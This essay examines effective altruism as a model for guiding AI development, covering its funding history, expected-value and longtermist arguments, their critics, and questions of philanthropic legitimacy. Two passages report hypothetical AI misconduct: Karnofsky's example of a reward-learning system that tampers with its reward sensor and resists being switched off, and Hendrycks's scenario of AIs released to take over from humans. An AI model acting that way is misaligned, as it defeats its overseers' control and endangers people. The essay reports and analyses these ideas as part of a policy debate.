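# Effective altruism as a model for guiding AI development: the criticisms and the alternatives

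## What effective altruism is and how it came to shape AI safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a method for using evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most, and then acting on the findings. It took shape around 2009 among Oxford philosophers who pledged part of their income to cost-effective charities. Since the mid-2010s, people in the movement have also put money, careers and ideas into AI safety, which is research and policy work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, mainly very capable ones. Many of them now work at the companies that build those systems.

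People now argue publicly about whether this was a good way to guide a technology. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who attended the movement's New York conference in October 2026, credits its "pioneers" with the fact that anyone takes AI risk very seriously today, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Critics answer that a few like-minded people, backed by a few donors, also decided which dangers deserved attention without consulting anyone else.

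### The main terms

The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people founding a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, voted on what to call it. They adopted no official definition. William MacAskill, one of the seventeen, later offered a precise one in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019). It combines an intellectual project, to work out with evidence and careful reasoning how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, and a practical project, to use the answers to improve the world. He tentatively understood "good" in impartial and welfarist terms, meaning that wellbeing is what matters and everyone's counts equally, whatever their country.

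This definition doesn't specify how much anyone has to give, and MacAskill denies that EA is utilitarianism under another name. Utilitarians hold that people must always produce the greatest total wellbeing, whatever the personal sacrifice and by whatever means, while EA as he defines it has no such rule. He acknowledges that he designed the definition partly to fit what people in the movement do and partly to make it acceptable to many moral outlooks. It is therefore a fair guide to the movement's aims, but answering complaints about what its members have done requires evidence of their conduct.

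Much of the reasoning in effective altruism uses expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* reported in 2022 that GiveWell, a charity evaluator with roots in the same circles, had calculated that the $187 million it directed to malaria nets and medicine in 2021 saved over 36,000 lives. That comes to about $5,200 a life, or roughly 190 lives per million dollars. If a million dollars of AI research lowered the chance of human extinction by one in ten million, the expected saving among the eight billion people alive would be 800 lives, about four times as many. People can count nets and malaria deaths, but the one in ten million is a supposition, and nobody knows how to measure the real figure.

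An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of any other permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. Longtermism is the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in what we do now. MIT Technology Review treats longtermism as the belief that unlikely existential threats are humanity's most pressing problems, which confuses the view with one conclusion that people draw from it. People can reach that conclusion without being longtermists. All 800 lives mentioned above belong to people already born, and Zach Robinson notes in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA* that some who work on global catastrophes justify the work purely by its effect on people alive today.

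### From a giving pledge to AI

In November 2009 Toby Ord, his wife Bernadette Young and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members promise to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. It had 23 founding members. Within a year 64 people had joined and pledged $21 million between them, according to Giving What We Can's *Our history*. According to the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, the Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2011 as an umbrella body for Giving What We Can and a new careers service, 80,000 Hours. The Centre now runs the forum and the main conferences and supports hundreds of local groups.

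The large money came from another source, Good Ventures, a foundation that Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, had set up. Good Ventures formed a partnership with GiveWell to look for causes beyond GiveWell's usual charities. That partnership grew into Open Philanthropy, which became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

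Coefficient Giving (2025) takes credit for "jumpstarting" the field of AI safety from 2015 on. The decisive step came in May 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who was then running Open Philanthropy, announced that AI risk would be a major priority. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) focuses on "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

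Open Philanthropy judged causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how far more money would help). Karnofsky made the case for importance in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where he put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more. He feared misuse by authoritarians or terrorists, and accidents in which a capable system pursues a goal that its designers specified badly. One of his examples is a system that learns from a reward signal, as a game-playing program learns from its score. If it became clever enough, it might tamper with the sensor that reports the reward and resist anyone who tried to switch it off. Karnofsky did not think such a catastrophe likely, but he thought the stakes were high enough to make the risk important anyway.

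His main doubt had long been about tractability, since work on a technology decades away might be futile. He changed his mind because he came to think the technology might be nearer than he had assumed, and because conversations convinced him there were technical problems worth starting on. He also warned that it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good, for instance by feeding alarmist press coverage that led to bad regulation. Open Philanthropy's general policy was to support work even if it was more than 90 per cent likely to fail, provided the expected value was high enough.

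Of the three criteria, neglectedness did the most to determine how much influence the movement would have. Karnofsky found only a few organisations devoted to the risks, most of them with ties to EA, and apart from Elon Musk he knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. A donor who looks for neglected fields will tend to become one of the largest donors in any field they choose, even if nobody wants power over it.

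Effective altruism brought people as well as money into AI. Forlini (2026) recounts in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that many adherents took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could do humanity great good and great harm. In 2025 the careers service 80,000 Hours also changed course, committing its new effort to helping people work on a safe transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work (*We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, 2025). It thought it plausible that companies would build AGI by 2030.

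### Four parts of the model

People who praise or attack EA as a way of guiding AI can easily conflate four things. The first is a way of reasoning, the impartial calculation described above. The second is the small group of people who do the reasoning, many of them with similar educations and careers. The third is the private money available to act on the results, and the fourth is that the group doesn't have to answer to anyone.

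Effective altruism's method of calculation can be separated from its use of private wealth. A health ministry that ranks treatments by the healthy years they provide per pound reasons much as effective altruists do, but it spends taxes, and voters can remove the government that runs it. A billionaire who endows an opera house spends private money, answers to nobody, and need not calculate anything. A proof that this sort of calculation misleads would therefore count against the ministry's approach but not the billionaire's, while an argument that rich people should not steer public affairs would apply only to the billionaire.

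Critics object to different parts of effective altruism (EA). Timnit Gebru, who founded an AI ethics institute, questioned its reasoning, telling MIT Technology Review that she found it "very strange" that anyone trying to do the most good should end up working on artificial general intelligence. Luke Kemp, a researcher on existential risk at Cambridge, told the magazine that a few key funders with a particular ideology select, consciously or not, the ideas that suit them. He could be right about that even if the ideas are correct. Farhad Ebrahimi, president of a foundation that hands its wealth to the communities it serves, said that EA's approach seemed "very 'benevolent dictator'" to him, an objection that could hold even if EA's calculations are sound.

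MacAskill closes his essay by separating objections that would leave EA little place in our moral lives from "in-house debates about how to do the most good". The distinction is useful, but it omits a third kind of objection, which concerns only the fourth part. Someone can admire EA as a guide to giving away their own salary, agree with its adherents about AI, and still deny that those adherents have the right to settle the matter for everyone else.

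Coefficient Giving argues that philanthropy should pay for AI safety because competition rewards companies for pressing ahead while the risks fall on other people, and because governments attend to their own voters and so leave gaps. This is a decent case for private money, but it doesn't show that these particular donors and advisers should direct it, or that nobody should check them. Coefficient Giving concedes that a company that makes no profit eventually runs out of money, while philanthropy has no such mechanism to push funds towards better uses. Karnofsky was aware of the problem when he ran the organisation. He told Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Giving in the Light of Reason* that there is plenty of argument about what governments and companies should do, but "very little debate about what foundations" should do.

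In practice the parts influence one another. Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, describes a possible echo chamber that could form. The Centre defers to experienced people about which causes matter most. If they favour existential risk, it may invite more people who work on existential risk to the next meeting of leaders, whose views then confirm the original choice. The calculation is also least exact for AI. Coefficient Giving says that a formal estimate for each grant is less illuminating for goals such as lowering the probability of a catastrophe, so its staff rely more on qualitative comparison. Much of the "way of reasoning" about AI therefore depends on the judgement of the people doing it, so criticism of those people bears more on the method than a list of separate parts suggests.

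### Who counts as an effective altruist

EA has no leader, no spokesperson and no agreed test of membership, so it can be hard to say who belongs. The hardest case is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In September 2026 a political adviser to President Trump wrote a memo, part of a wider campaign against the movement, that named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among those who built the EA network. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports the memo alongside their denials. Dario Amodei insists he is not a member. Daniela Amodei has said of the EA label, "I don't identify with that terminology", and Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, says EA is "not a theme of the organization". Yet Daniela Amodei is married to Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic.

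The two sides use different tests for who counts as an effective altruist. The Amodeis go by what people call themselves, and the adviser went by personal ties. Under MacAskill's definition, the test is what people do, so a person could practise effective altruism without having heard of it. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) treats EA as a single movement that has grown too close to AI companies, but how strong this charge looks depends on whom one counts.

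People also disagree about what the movement is mainly about, and the answer depends on whether one looks at funding or attention. Robinson told AFP, the news agency behind eNCA's article, that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety", and that global health and development has for many years received much more money than AI. Older figures support this: Open Philanthropy put 42 per cent of its 2017 spending into global health and 15 per cent into AI risk. But at the Centre's main conferences in 2023, existential risk took up 64 per cent of the main-stage programming on specific causes, compared with 21 per cent for global health and development. Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention.

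Some people who used to call themselves effective altruists no longer do. The essay *Whither cause prioritization and connection with the good?*, posted on the movement's own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now say only that they work on AI safety, and local groups that have taken neutral names. This is one insider's impression, and the retreat that opens the essay is partly fictional. But the number of people taking part in the Centre's programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent in 2025, after two years of decline, according to its progress report, *Building sustainable momentum*. Coefficient Giving also said when it changed its name that its relationship with EA would stay the same. Still, a survey of people who call themselves effective altruists will miss many whom the movement trained or paid, and a list of everyone who ever took its money will include many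 who never shared its views.

### Private judgement and legitimacy

For some purposes, the label "effective altruist" hardly matters. If Amodei decides whether to release a powerful model, he makes a decision with public consequences, though the public did not choose him and cannot remove him. Such a decision is a private judgement. Open Philanthropy's choice of AI as a priority in 2016 was also a private judgement. Karnofsky (2016) says in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence* that Open Philanthropy designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and programme officers.

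Private judgement is ordinary and often harmless. Newspaper editors exercise it, as does anyone who founds a hospital. It becomes contentious as its consequences grow and the people affected lose any means of refusing them. Critics then begin to question its legitimacy. A decision is legitimate if the way it was made gives those affected reason to accept it even if they disagree with it, as people who voted for the losing side in a fair election have reason to accept the result. A legitimate decision can still be wrong, since voters in a fair election may choose an incompetent leader, and a donor who is accountable to no one may still make a good decision, such as funding an excellent vaccine. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* observes that questions about the legitimacy of philanthropic money are growing more pronounced. Tuna and Moskovitz alone have given away more than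 $5 billion.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

No single kind of evidence will settle whether EA is a good model, because being right and being entitled to decide are separate matters. We can use philosophical argument to test whether expected value is a sound guide when the probabilities are tiny or unknown, and to examine what could entitle a few people to decide for the rest, but not to learn how any real funder behaves. Studies of the AI safety community provide evidence about whether its members reach their beliefs independently or pick them up from one another, though a belief that spreads by imitation may still be true.

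Records of grants and jobs show who paid whom and who worked where. It is harder to establish whether the money or the job changed a decision, which requires case histories of OpenAI, Anthropic and the collapsed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. These histories can trace a decision from the inside, but nobody can rerun events with different people in charge. Dated predictions make it possible to check how well people foresaw events. This is important here because the most natural defence of letting a small group decide is that it foresaw more than everyone else.

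Public statements and opinion surveys can show whether people in the movement want something that the wider public does not, above all a handover. A handover is the transfer of final authority over society's decisions from people to AI systems. Trials of public deliberation, in which organisers choose ordinary people by lot and give them time to study AI, test whether the public could do part of the work of guiding AI development. Laws and proposals show what powers over AI companies governments have taken or might take. Once a law is in force, its record also shows whether anyone uses it.

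## Arguments about the method: deciding by expected value

Open Philanthropy's three criteria, importance, tractability and neglectedness, are a rough way to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do. Neglectedness matters because the first people to tackle a problem tend to take on the most productive work, so an extra dollar should do more good where few people are already working. To compare reducing a risk with buying malaria nets, a donor can multiply the loss at stake by how much the money would reduce its probability, then divide by the cost to get an expected value per dollar.

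For AI, the result depends heavily on the size of the loss, and that depends on who counts.

### Adding future generations

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second's delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the cluster of galaxies that includes our own, loses more than ten trillion potential lives. He assumed that it has ten trillion stars and that ten billion people could live around each. He still concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the potential lives, while extinction would lose them all. By his estimate, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

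Bostrom also considered someone who cares about people who exist or will exist, but sees no loss in possible people never being born. For that person, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive. Bostrom judged this loss similar in scale to world poverty and disease, so reducing the risk would be very important but would not override everything else. Such a person might even want faster technological development, if it could save people now alive from dying of old age.

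Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* that the most important feature of what we do today is its effect on the far future, which they take to begin about a century from now. They apply this view, called strong longtermism, to decisions about how to spend money and which career to choose.

An obvious objection is that the effects of anything we do now will fade long before then. Greaves and MacAskill answer that some situations tend to last once reached. Extinction is one, since humanity would be very unlikely to evolve again. Rule by a superintelligent AI could be another, because such a system could copy itself indefinitely and would never age. If the world may soon settle into one of these states, even a small influence on which one could matter for as long as the state lasts.

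### A billion dollars of AI safety

Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1 per cent chance of AI causing a catastrophe as bad as extinction within a century, and that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth. The spending would then lower the chance by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, which works out to at least one in a trillion for each $100.

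Counting only the eight billion people alive today, $100 saves 0.008 lives on average, or one life per $12,500. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, which is about three times as many. The table shows the same calculation with people not yet born included.

| Lives counted | Number at stake | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
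| People alive now | 8 billion | 0.008 |
| Future people, if humanity stays on Earth for a million years | 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) | 100 |
| Future people, with a very slim chance of settling the solar system | 10¹⁸ | 1 million |
| Future people on Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion |
| Malaria nets, for comparison | | 0.025 |

The first and second rows differ only in the number of people, but the benefit is 12,500 times larger in the second. With a margin that large, mistakes about AI hardly matter. Even if the billion dollars did a thousand times less good than Greaves and MacAskill suppose, AI safety would still do four times as much good as nets.

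In the first row, the result depends on the guesses about AI. Greaves and MacAskill chose 0.1 per cent as a cautious figure and cite a survey of 352 AI researchers whose median answer was 5 per cent. If only that figure is changed to 5 per cent, $100 spent on AI saves 0.4 present lives, sixteen times as many as nets. AI also came out ahead in the earlier example, where a million dollars of AI research saved 800 lives, because that example assumed ten times as much risk reduction for the money. Greaves and MacAskill's figure of one in a hundred is a judgement, and they acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

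The calculation also assumes that a life counts equally whenever it occurs. If lives counted for 1 per cent less with each year into the future, the 100 trillion future lives in the second row would count as only about ten billion, and nets would again have the higher expected value. Greaves and MacAskill reply that almost all moral philosophers reject discounting people's welfare merely because they live later.

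The other assumption is that the field is still neglected. When Greaves and MacAskill were writing, the only major foundation focused on AI risk spent under $30 million a year on it. They say they are unsure whether their conclusion would hold if a tenth of the world's income already went to such causes. Greaves and Tarsney likewise observe in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) that the standard case for longtermism covers only a few risks and choices, at present levels of spending. That case doesn't show that AI safety will remain the best use of a donor's money however much other people give.

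### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly fail, and the thousand people you could have saved will die. Philosophers call a theory that always favours such gambles "fanatical". The 2020 essay *Against longtermism* made a practical version of this complaint, arguing that someone who reasons this way can defeat the case for any charity by fiddling with the numbers.

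Greaves and MacAskill call this one of the most plausible ways in which their argument might fail. Their first defence is that the alternatives are also strange. Suppose a long series of gambles begins with a certain benefit, and each gamble is very slightly less likely to pay off than the one before but offers a far bigger prize. Someone who accepts every step ends up with a tiny chance of an enormous prize, while refusing means holding that at some point no prize, however large, could make up for a minute drop in probability, say from 50 per cent to 49.9. This is a real difficulty for the critics, but it doesn't show that the fanatical option is right, because every option is unattractive.

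The second defence is that the probabilities in the AI case aren't so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a helmet. A billion dollars that cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000 would have ten times that chance of making a difference. This is a good answer for a whole society or a very large foundation. It's much weaker for an individual, since on the same figures a gift of $10,000 has a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, and Greaves and MacAskill accept that their case is less clear for individuals.

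The estimated size of the future depends on a second small probability. In the calculation behind the main estimate, a 0.01 per cent chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, more than all the scenarios confined to Earth combined. Someone who distrusts such small probabilities can instead use the second row of the table, which assumes only that humanity survives on Earth for a million years.

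### Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) disputes, among other things, that humanity can expect to last that long. He accepts for the sake of argument that a future with more happy people is better, but argues that the usual calculations greatly overstate the benefits.

The first mistake concerns risks that recur. In a later paper, Bostrom valued a cut in existential risk of one-millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives, assuming that Earth could support a billion people for a billion years. Thorstad points out that humanity would have to survive ten million centuries for that future to happen. Even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long would require an extinction risk below about two in a million in every century. Many longtermists put the risk this century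 at 15 to 20 per cent, and people alive now can do little about the risk a thousand centuries from now.

The second mistake is to ignore the dangers that remain after one has been averted. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving one century and a 64 per cent chance of surviving two. Adding up these chances for all future centuries gives an expected future of about four centuries. At ten billion lives a century, that is 40 billion lives, compared with Greaves and MacAskill's 100 trillion. In the worked example, the benefit of $100 falls from 100 lives to 0.04, which is only slightly better than nets. If the risk is 1 per cent a century, the benefit is about one life, which is still forty times better than nets.

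In this model, the more dangerous people think the coming centuries will be, the less value they should see in removing any one danger, because another will probably cause human extinction anyway. Longtermists often present high risk as a reason to work on reducing it, but here it is partly a reason to fund malaria nets instead.

Thorstad's main example is biosecurity. He started from a published estimate for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of biological extinction by 1 per cent. One version of the estimate put the cost at $31 to $1,600 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumed that total risk was 20 per cent a century and that the programme would affect only the present century, the cost rose to between $60,000 and $3.1 million. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

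The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection in which fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Alexandrie and Eden (2025) answer the question in their title, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, with "not in standard population models".

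One reader objected, in a comment headed *There's a typo in the title of this post*, that these disagreements are about how risk and population will develop, and that Thorstad finds no fault with the moral mathematics. That's fair, but a donor needs the empirical assumptions to be right as well.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives a more serious reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. Thorstad's calculation holds the risk constant, but very advanced technology might reduce it almost to zero for billions of years. Suppose there's a 10 per cent chance that such safety is possible, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing else kills us before we reach it. The value of preventing extinction then falls only a hundredfold. In the second row of the table, that leaves one life per $100, and on the main estimate the reduction matters very little.

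This is correct in terms of expected value, since a 1 per cent chance of a vast future is still worth a vast amount. But a reader commenting on the post pointed out that the case now needs extra premises, including that technology could remove nearly every other risk and that people would then choose to have a great many children. The argument once again depends on a small probability of an extreme outcome, for which nobody has much evidence, so the second row does not help anyone who wanted to avoid relying on long shots.

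### Ignorance of long-run effects

The calculations so far have assumed that the money helps. Greaves and MacAskill ask us to imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who would probably have missed the enormous value of hastening the scientific revolution and might instead have supported spreading Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be just as unaware of what matters most.

Not knowing an action's distant effects is harmless when they are as likely to be good as bad, because the unknown effects cancel out. A trip to the shops, for example, may change who gets born centuries from now, but it's as likely to change things for the better as for the worse. Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire. To the objection that there may be considerations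 nobody has thought of yet, they reply that a rational choice can only be based on the information people have.

But uncertainty about the direction of an effect is a bigger problem than uncertainty about its size. Suppose a billion dollars has a 60 per cent chance of lowering the risk and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected benefit drops to a fifth, and AI still beats nets by 800 to one in the second row. If the chance of lowering the risk is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is zero. If it is 40 per cent, the expected harm is as large as the expected benefit was at 60 per cent, because the size of the future multiplies harm as well as good. The size of the future therefore doesn't help us decide whether to support a project that might either lower or raise the risk. It's easy to believe that research into detecting dangerous behaviour in AI systems does more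 good than harm, but this is much less obvious for a grant that helps a new company build those systems.

Greaves and MacAskill also consider the preference for known odds, which they think is irrational. Many of us would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, and funding malaria nets seems more like betting on the first urn. Even if this preference were rational, they add, an altruist should care about how uncertain the world's prospects are rather than how uncertain their own contribution is, and the odds of extinction are already unknown. This argument addresses a dislike of uncertainty but doesn't supply the missing probabilities, and they admit that how to assess those remains contentious.

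### What a calculation can overlook

In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2026) argues that better numbers would not fix the method. She says effective altruism treats giving as investment and looks for the largest measurable return, which steers donors towards improvements within the existing economic system and away from movements that want to change it. She thinks the method also hides some wrongs altogether, because people can recognise many injustices only if they know the history of the institutions that produced them.

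A donor in Alabama in 1955 choosing between paying for school meals and supporting the Montgomery bus boycott could easily have counted the meals. The boycott had no prior success rate, and one of its achievements was making people see segregated seating as an injustice.

Effective altruists can reply that expected value doesn't require a measurable outcome. The donor could estimate the boycott's chance of success, just as Open Philanthropy backed AI projects that it thought would probably fail. The movement's support for AI safety is also evidence against the charge that it funds only what it can measure. But this reply doesn't answer Crary's other point, that somebody has to notice an injustice before anyone can estimate the value of ending it. A calculation of total wellbeing gives no particular reason to go and listen to the people who are protesting.

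Crary says the same thing has happened with AI. She argues that longtermism encourages people to discount the technology's present harms, such as biased algorithms, exploited workers and heavy energy use, for the sake of a technological paradise, and that it lends moral support to companies racing to build AGI. The first claim follows fairly directly from the table, where almost any present harm is trivial beside 10²⁴ lives. The second fits Bostrom's argument badly, because if one percentage point of safety is worth ten million years of delay, a company that hurries is doing something terrible. An executive can still cite the vast future and ignore the case for delay, but the fair criticism then is that the executive has misused the argument.

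### Blissful AIs and human extinction

Bostrom assumes that human extinction would mean the loss of all future value. Extinction caused by AI may be an exception, because the machines that wiped us out could go on to build a civilisation of their own, as the forum post *The standard case for delaying AI* points out. If that civilisation were full of happy minds, someone who adds up wellbeing without caring whose it is might conclude that little had been lost.

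The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks develops this into an attack on the movement in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He criticises utilitarianism applied to every being that can feel. If AIs become conscious and feel more pleasure than humans can while using less energy, the theory favours giving them the resources that humans would otherwise use. Hendrycks cites a paper in which Bostrom and Carl Shulman discuss a compromise that would leave humans 0.01 per cent of resources and give the rest to such AIs.

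He concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse extinction. But he worries that if voters decided to keep AIs under human control permanently, a utilitarian might regard this as a terrible waste of future happiness and be tempted to release AIs that could take over, accepting some risk of human extinction. This argument is about the theory, so it can't establish whether people at AI companies hold such views.

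The EA Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* called the article excellent and said that effective altruists needed to be ready with an answer. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction, and that a utilitarian has good reasons to want humans in charge, because AIs might feel nothing, suffer, or manage the future badly. The commenter also objected that Hendrycks rejects utilitarianism merely because he dislikes its conclusions.

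That last objection is weak, since philosophers routinely test moral theories by their implications, and most people would think a theory fails a basic test if it implies that humanity should be replaced. The point about uncertainty is better, but a utilitarian who became confident that AIs were blissful would lose that reason for keeping humans in control.

A firmer defence is that effective altruists needn't be utilitarians. Greaves and MacAskill say that some acts may be wrong however much good they would do, and deny that their view could justify atrocities in the name of the long term. Their estimates, however, partly support Hendrycks. They define "human" to include non-biological descendants of comparable moral status, so the future humans they want to protect could include digital beings. Their largest scenario, with 10⁴⁵ future lives, consists of digital life spread across the Milky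 Way.

### The case for present citizens alone

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley make an argument for AI safety that doesn't depend on longtermism. They object that the longtermist argument would have governments impose extreme burdens on people alive today for minute reductions in existential risk, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies. Voters would never accept this, so Shulman and Thornley instead use the cost-benefit analysis that the US government already applies to road safety and pollution.

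They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Using published estimates of the risks from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate that an American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car crash. They propose a programme of precautions costing less than $400 billion over ten years, and judge that it would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

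A catastrophe of that size would kill at least five of every nine people, so the programme would save 181,500 American lives on average. US agencies value a life by how much people will pay for a slightly lower risk of death, or how much extra pay they will accept for a slightly higher one. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley discount this by 7 per cent a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive, so the programme pays for itself even if only the benefits to them are counted. With assumptions they find more realistic, the benefits are over twenty times the costs.

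AI accounts for at most about $10 billion of the cost, and most of the rest is for pandemics. At the same valuation, the AI portion would be worth its cost if it lowered the decade's risk by about one in 65,000.

This is consistent with the first row of the table, where AI safety did worse than nets, because governments and donors have different alternatives. The whole programme would save about five million lives worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 a life. That's cheap for a government that pays millions to prevent one death on its roads, but expensive for a donor who can save a child from malaria for $4,000. Shulman and Thornley therefore show that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, but they leave open whether a philanthropist who cares only about people now alive should choose AI.

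Their argument avoids most of the objections to longtermism. It doesn't depend on a vast future, so neither Thorstad's corrections nor our ignorance about distant centuries affects it. The risk it considers, one in a thousand, is one that people ordinarily insure against. It also counts only human lives, so Hendrycks's objection about blissful machines doesn't apply.

This calculation doesn't answer Crary, because it measures value by what people will pay under present economic arrangements. Somebody also still has to supply the probabilities. Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk with a thought experiment. They consider every way the world might be, given what we know, and think it plausible that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one case out of a thousand. For the danger from AI, they rely largely on an estimate by Toby Ord, a founder of effective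 altruism, so a sceptic who distrusts the movement's judgement about AI will distrust this calculation too.

Shulman and Thornley would still let longtermists argue for their view in public. If longtermists persuaded Americans to give an average of $5 a year for the sake of future generations, the government could spend up to $1.65 billion a year on refuges from which survivors might rebuild civilisation. But Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to commit to asking governments for no more than their fellow citizens are willing to pay.

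## Arguments about authority: who is entitled to decide

Shulman and Thornley concede a point about authority when they limit what longtermists may ask for. They could be right about every probability in their estimate and still think their fellow citizens should make the final decision. Suppose a company wants to build a dam above a town, and its engineers have correctly worked out that the dam is very unlikely to burst and will do the town a lot of good. Most of us would still think the company has to ask the town's permission.

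The same objection applies to AI, and it rests on two premises. The first is that anyone who exposes other people to grave danger needs some standing to do so. The second, more controversial, is that good motives and good calculations don't supply that standing. If both are true, a private judgement that puts everyone at risk is objectionable even if it turns out well. Someone who thinks only results matter will reject the second premise, and would need to be shown instead that private judgement produces worse results. Critics of effective altruism make both arguments, often together.

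### Philanthropy as power

The political theorist Theodore Lechterman argues against donors' power in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020). He writes about global poverty, but most of his argument applies to any cause that rich people support.

He argues first that a slave whose kindly owner never interferes is still unfree, because the owner could interfere at any moment. Philosophers call this domination, and it depends on who holds the power, whether or not they use it. A village that relies on a foreign charity for its medicine is dominated in a milder way, since the donors decide what to provide and can leave when they find a village where the same money would do more good.

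Lechterman's other concern is equality. People become subordinate, in his sense, when others gain more influence through an irrelevant or unfair advantage. Someone with a loud voice shouldn't shout down opponents at a town meeting, because loudness doesn't make an opinion more credible. He thinks wealth is like loudness. People reasonably disagree about policy, so a donor who wins by outspending opponents has overpowered them without answering their arguments.

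His main example is American school reform. From the late 1990s a group of large foundations, including those of the Gates, Broad and Walton families, promoted choice, competition and performance-based evaluation in public education. They created advocacy groups, lobbied officials, helped elect sympathetic ones and gave conditional grants to schools short of cash. Surveys showed that ordinary people were much less likely than the wealthy to support market-oriented reforms, but opponents had no comparable money or organisation.

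Taken strictly, this argument is too broad, because it would condemn a rich abolitionist who paid for pamphlets against slavery. Lechterman can exempt such a person, because he allows donors to spend money to counteract the undue influence of other powerful forces, such as tobacco companies marketing in poor countries. A donor who pays for research that AI companies would rather not see can use this defence, but it is much less convincing from a donor who helps to finance or staff one of those companies.

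Lechterman also suggests that donors strengthen the voices of the people they want to help, or treat their projects as demonstrations. The second idea comes from the political theorist Rob Reich, who, Lechterman reports, considers foundations legitimate insofar as they pilot social programmes and then seek public approval for them. Reich's view fits some AI safety work well. A foundation could pay for a method of testing models and offer it to a government, which could adopt it, change it or drop it. But a company can't pilot the release of a dangerous model, because the trial would already expose the public to the danger.

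Lechterman considers an objection that he credits to Emma Saunders-Hastings, another theorist of philanthropy, and to Brian Berkey. Very poor people already live under other people's power, so aid that makes them less poor may free them. He replies that donors should still try not to replace one kind of domination with another, though he accepts exceptions in dire emergencies, when people may trade some respect for a better chance of survival. This exception is a large one for AI, because anyone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will say that we're in an emergency now, and people will then argue about who may declare one.

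In *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?* (2025), Christopher Freiman argues that the prevailing political criticisms of effective altruism are mistaken, starting with the charge that the movement neglects the root causes of suffering. Even if he is right, rebutting the charge that donors do too little in politics does not answer the objection over AI, which is that they may do too much.

### Who speaks for humanity

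Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked at institutes that study existential risk when they posted the first version of *Democratising Risk* in 2021. In the revised version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue that a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated their own field. This approach combines longtermism with the belief that we should maximise total wellbeing and the hope that technology will turn humans into something better.

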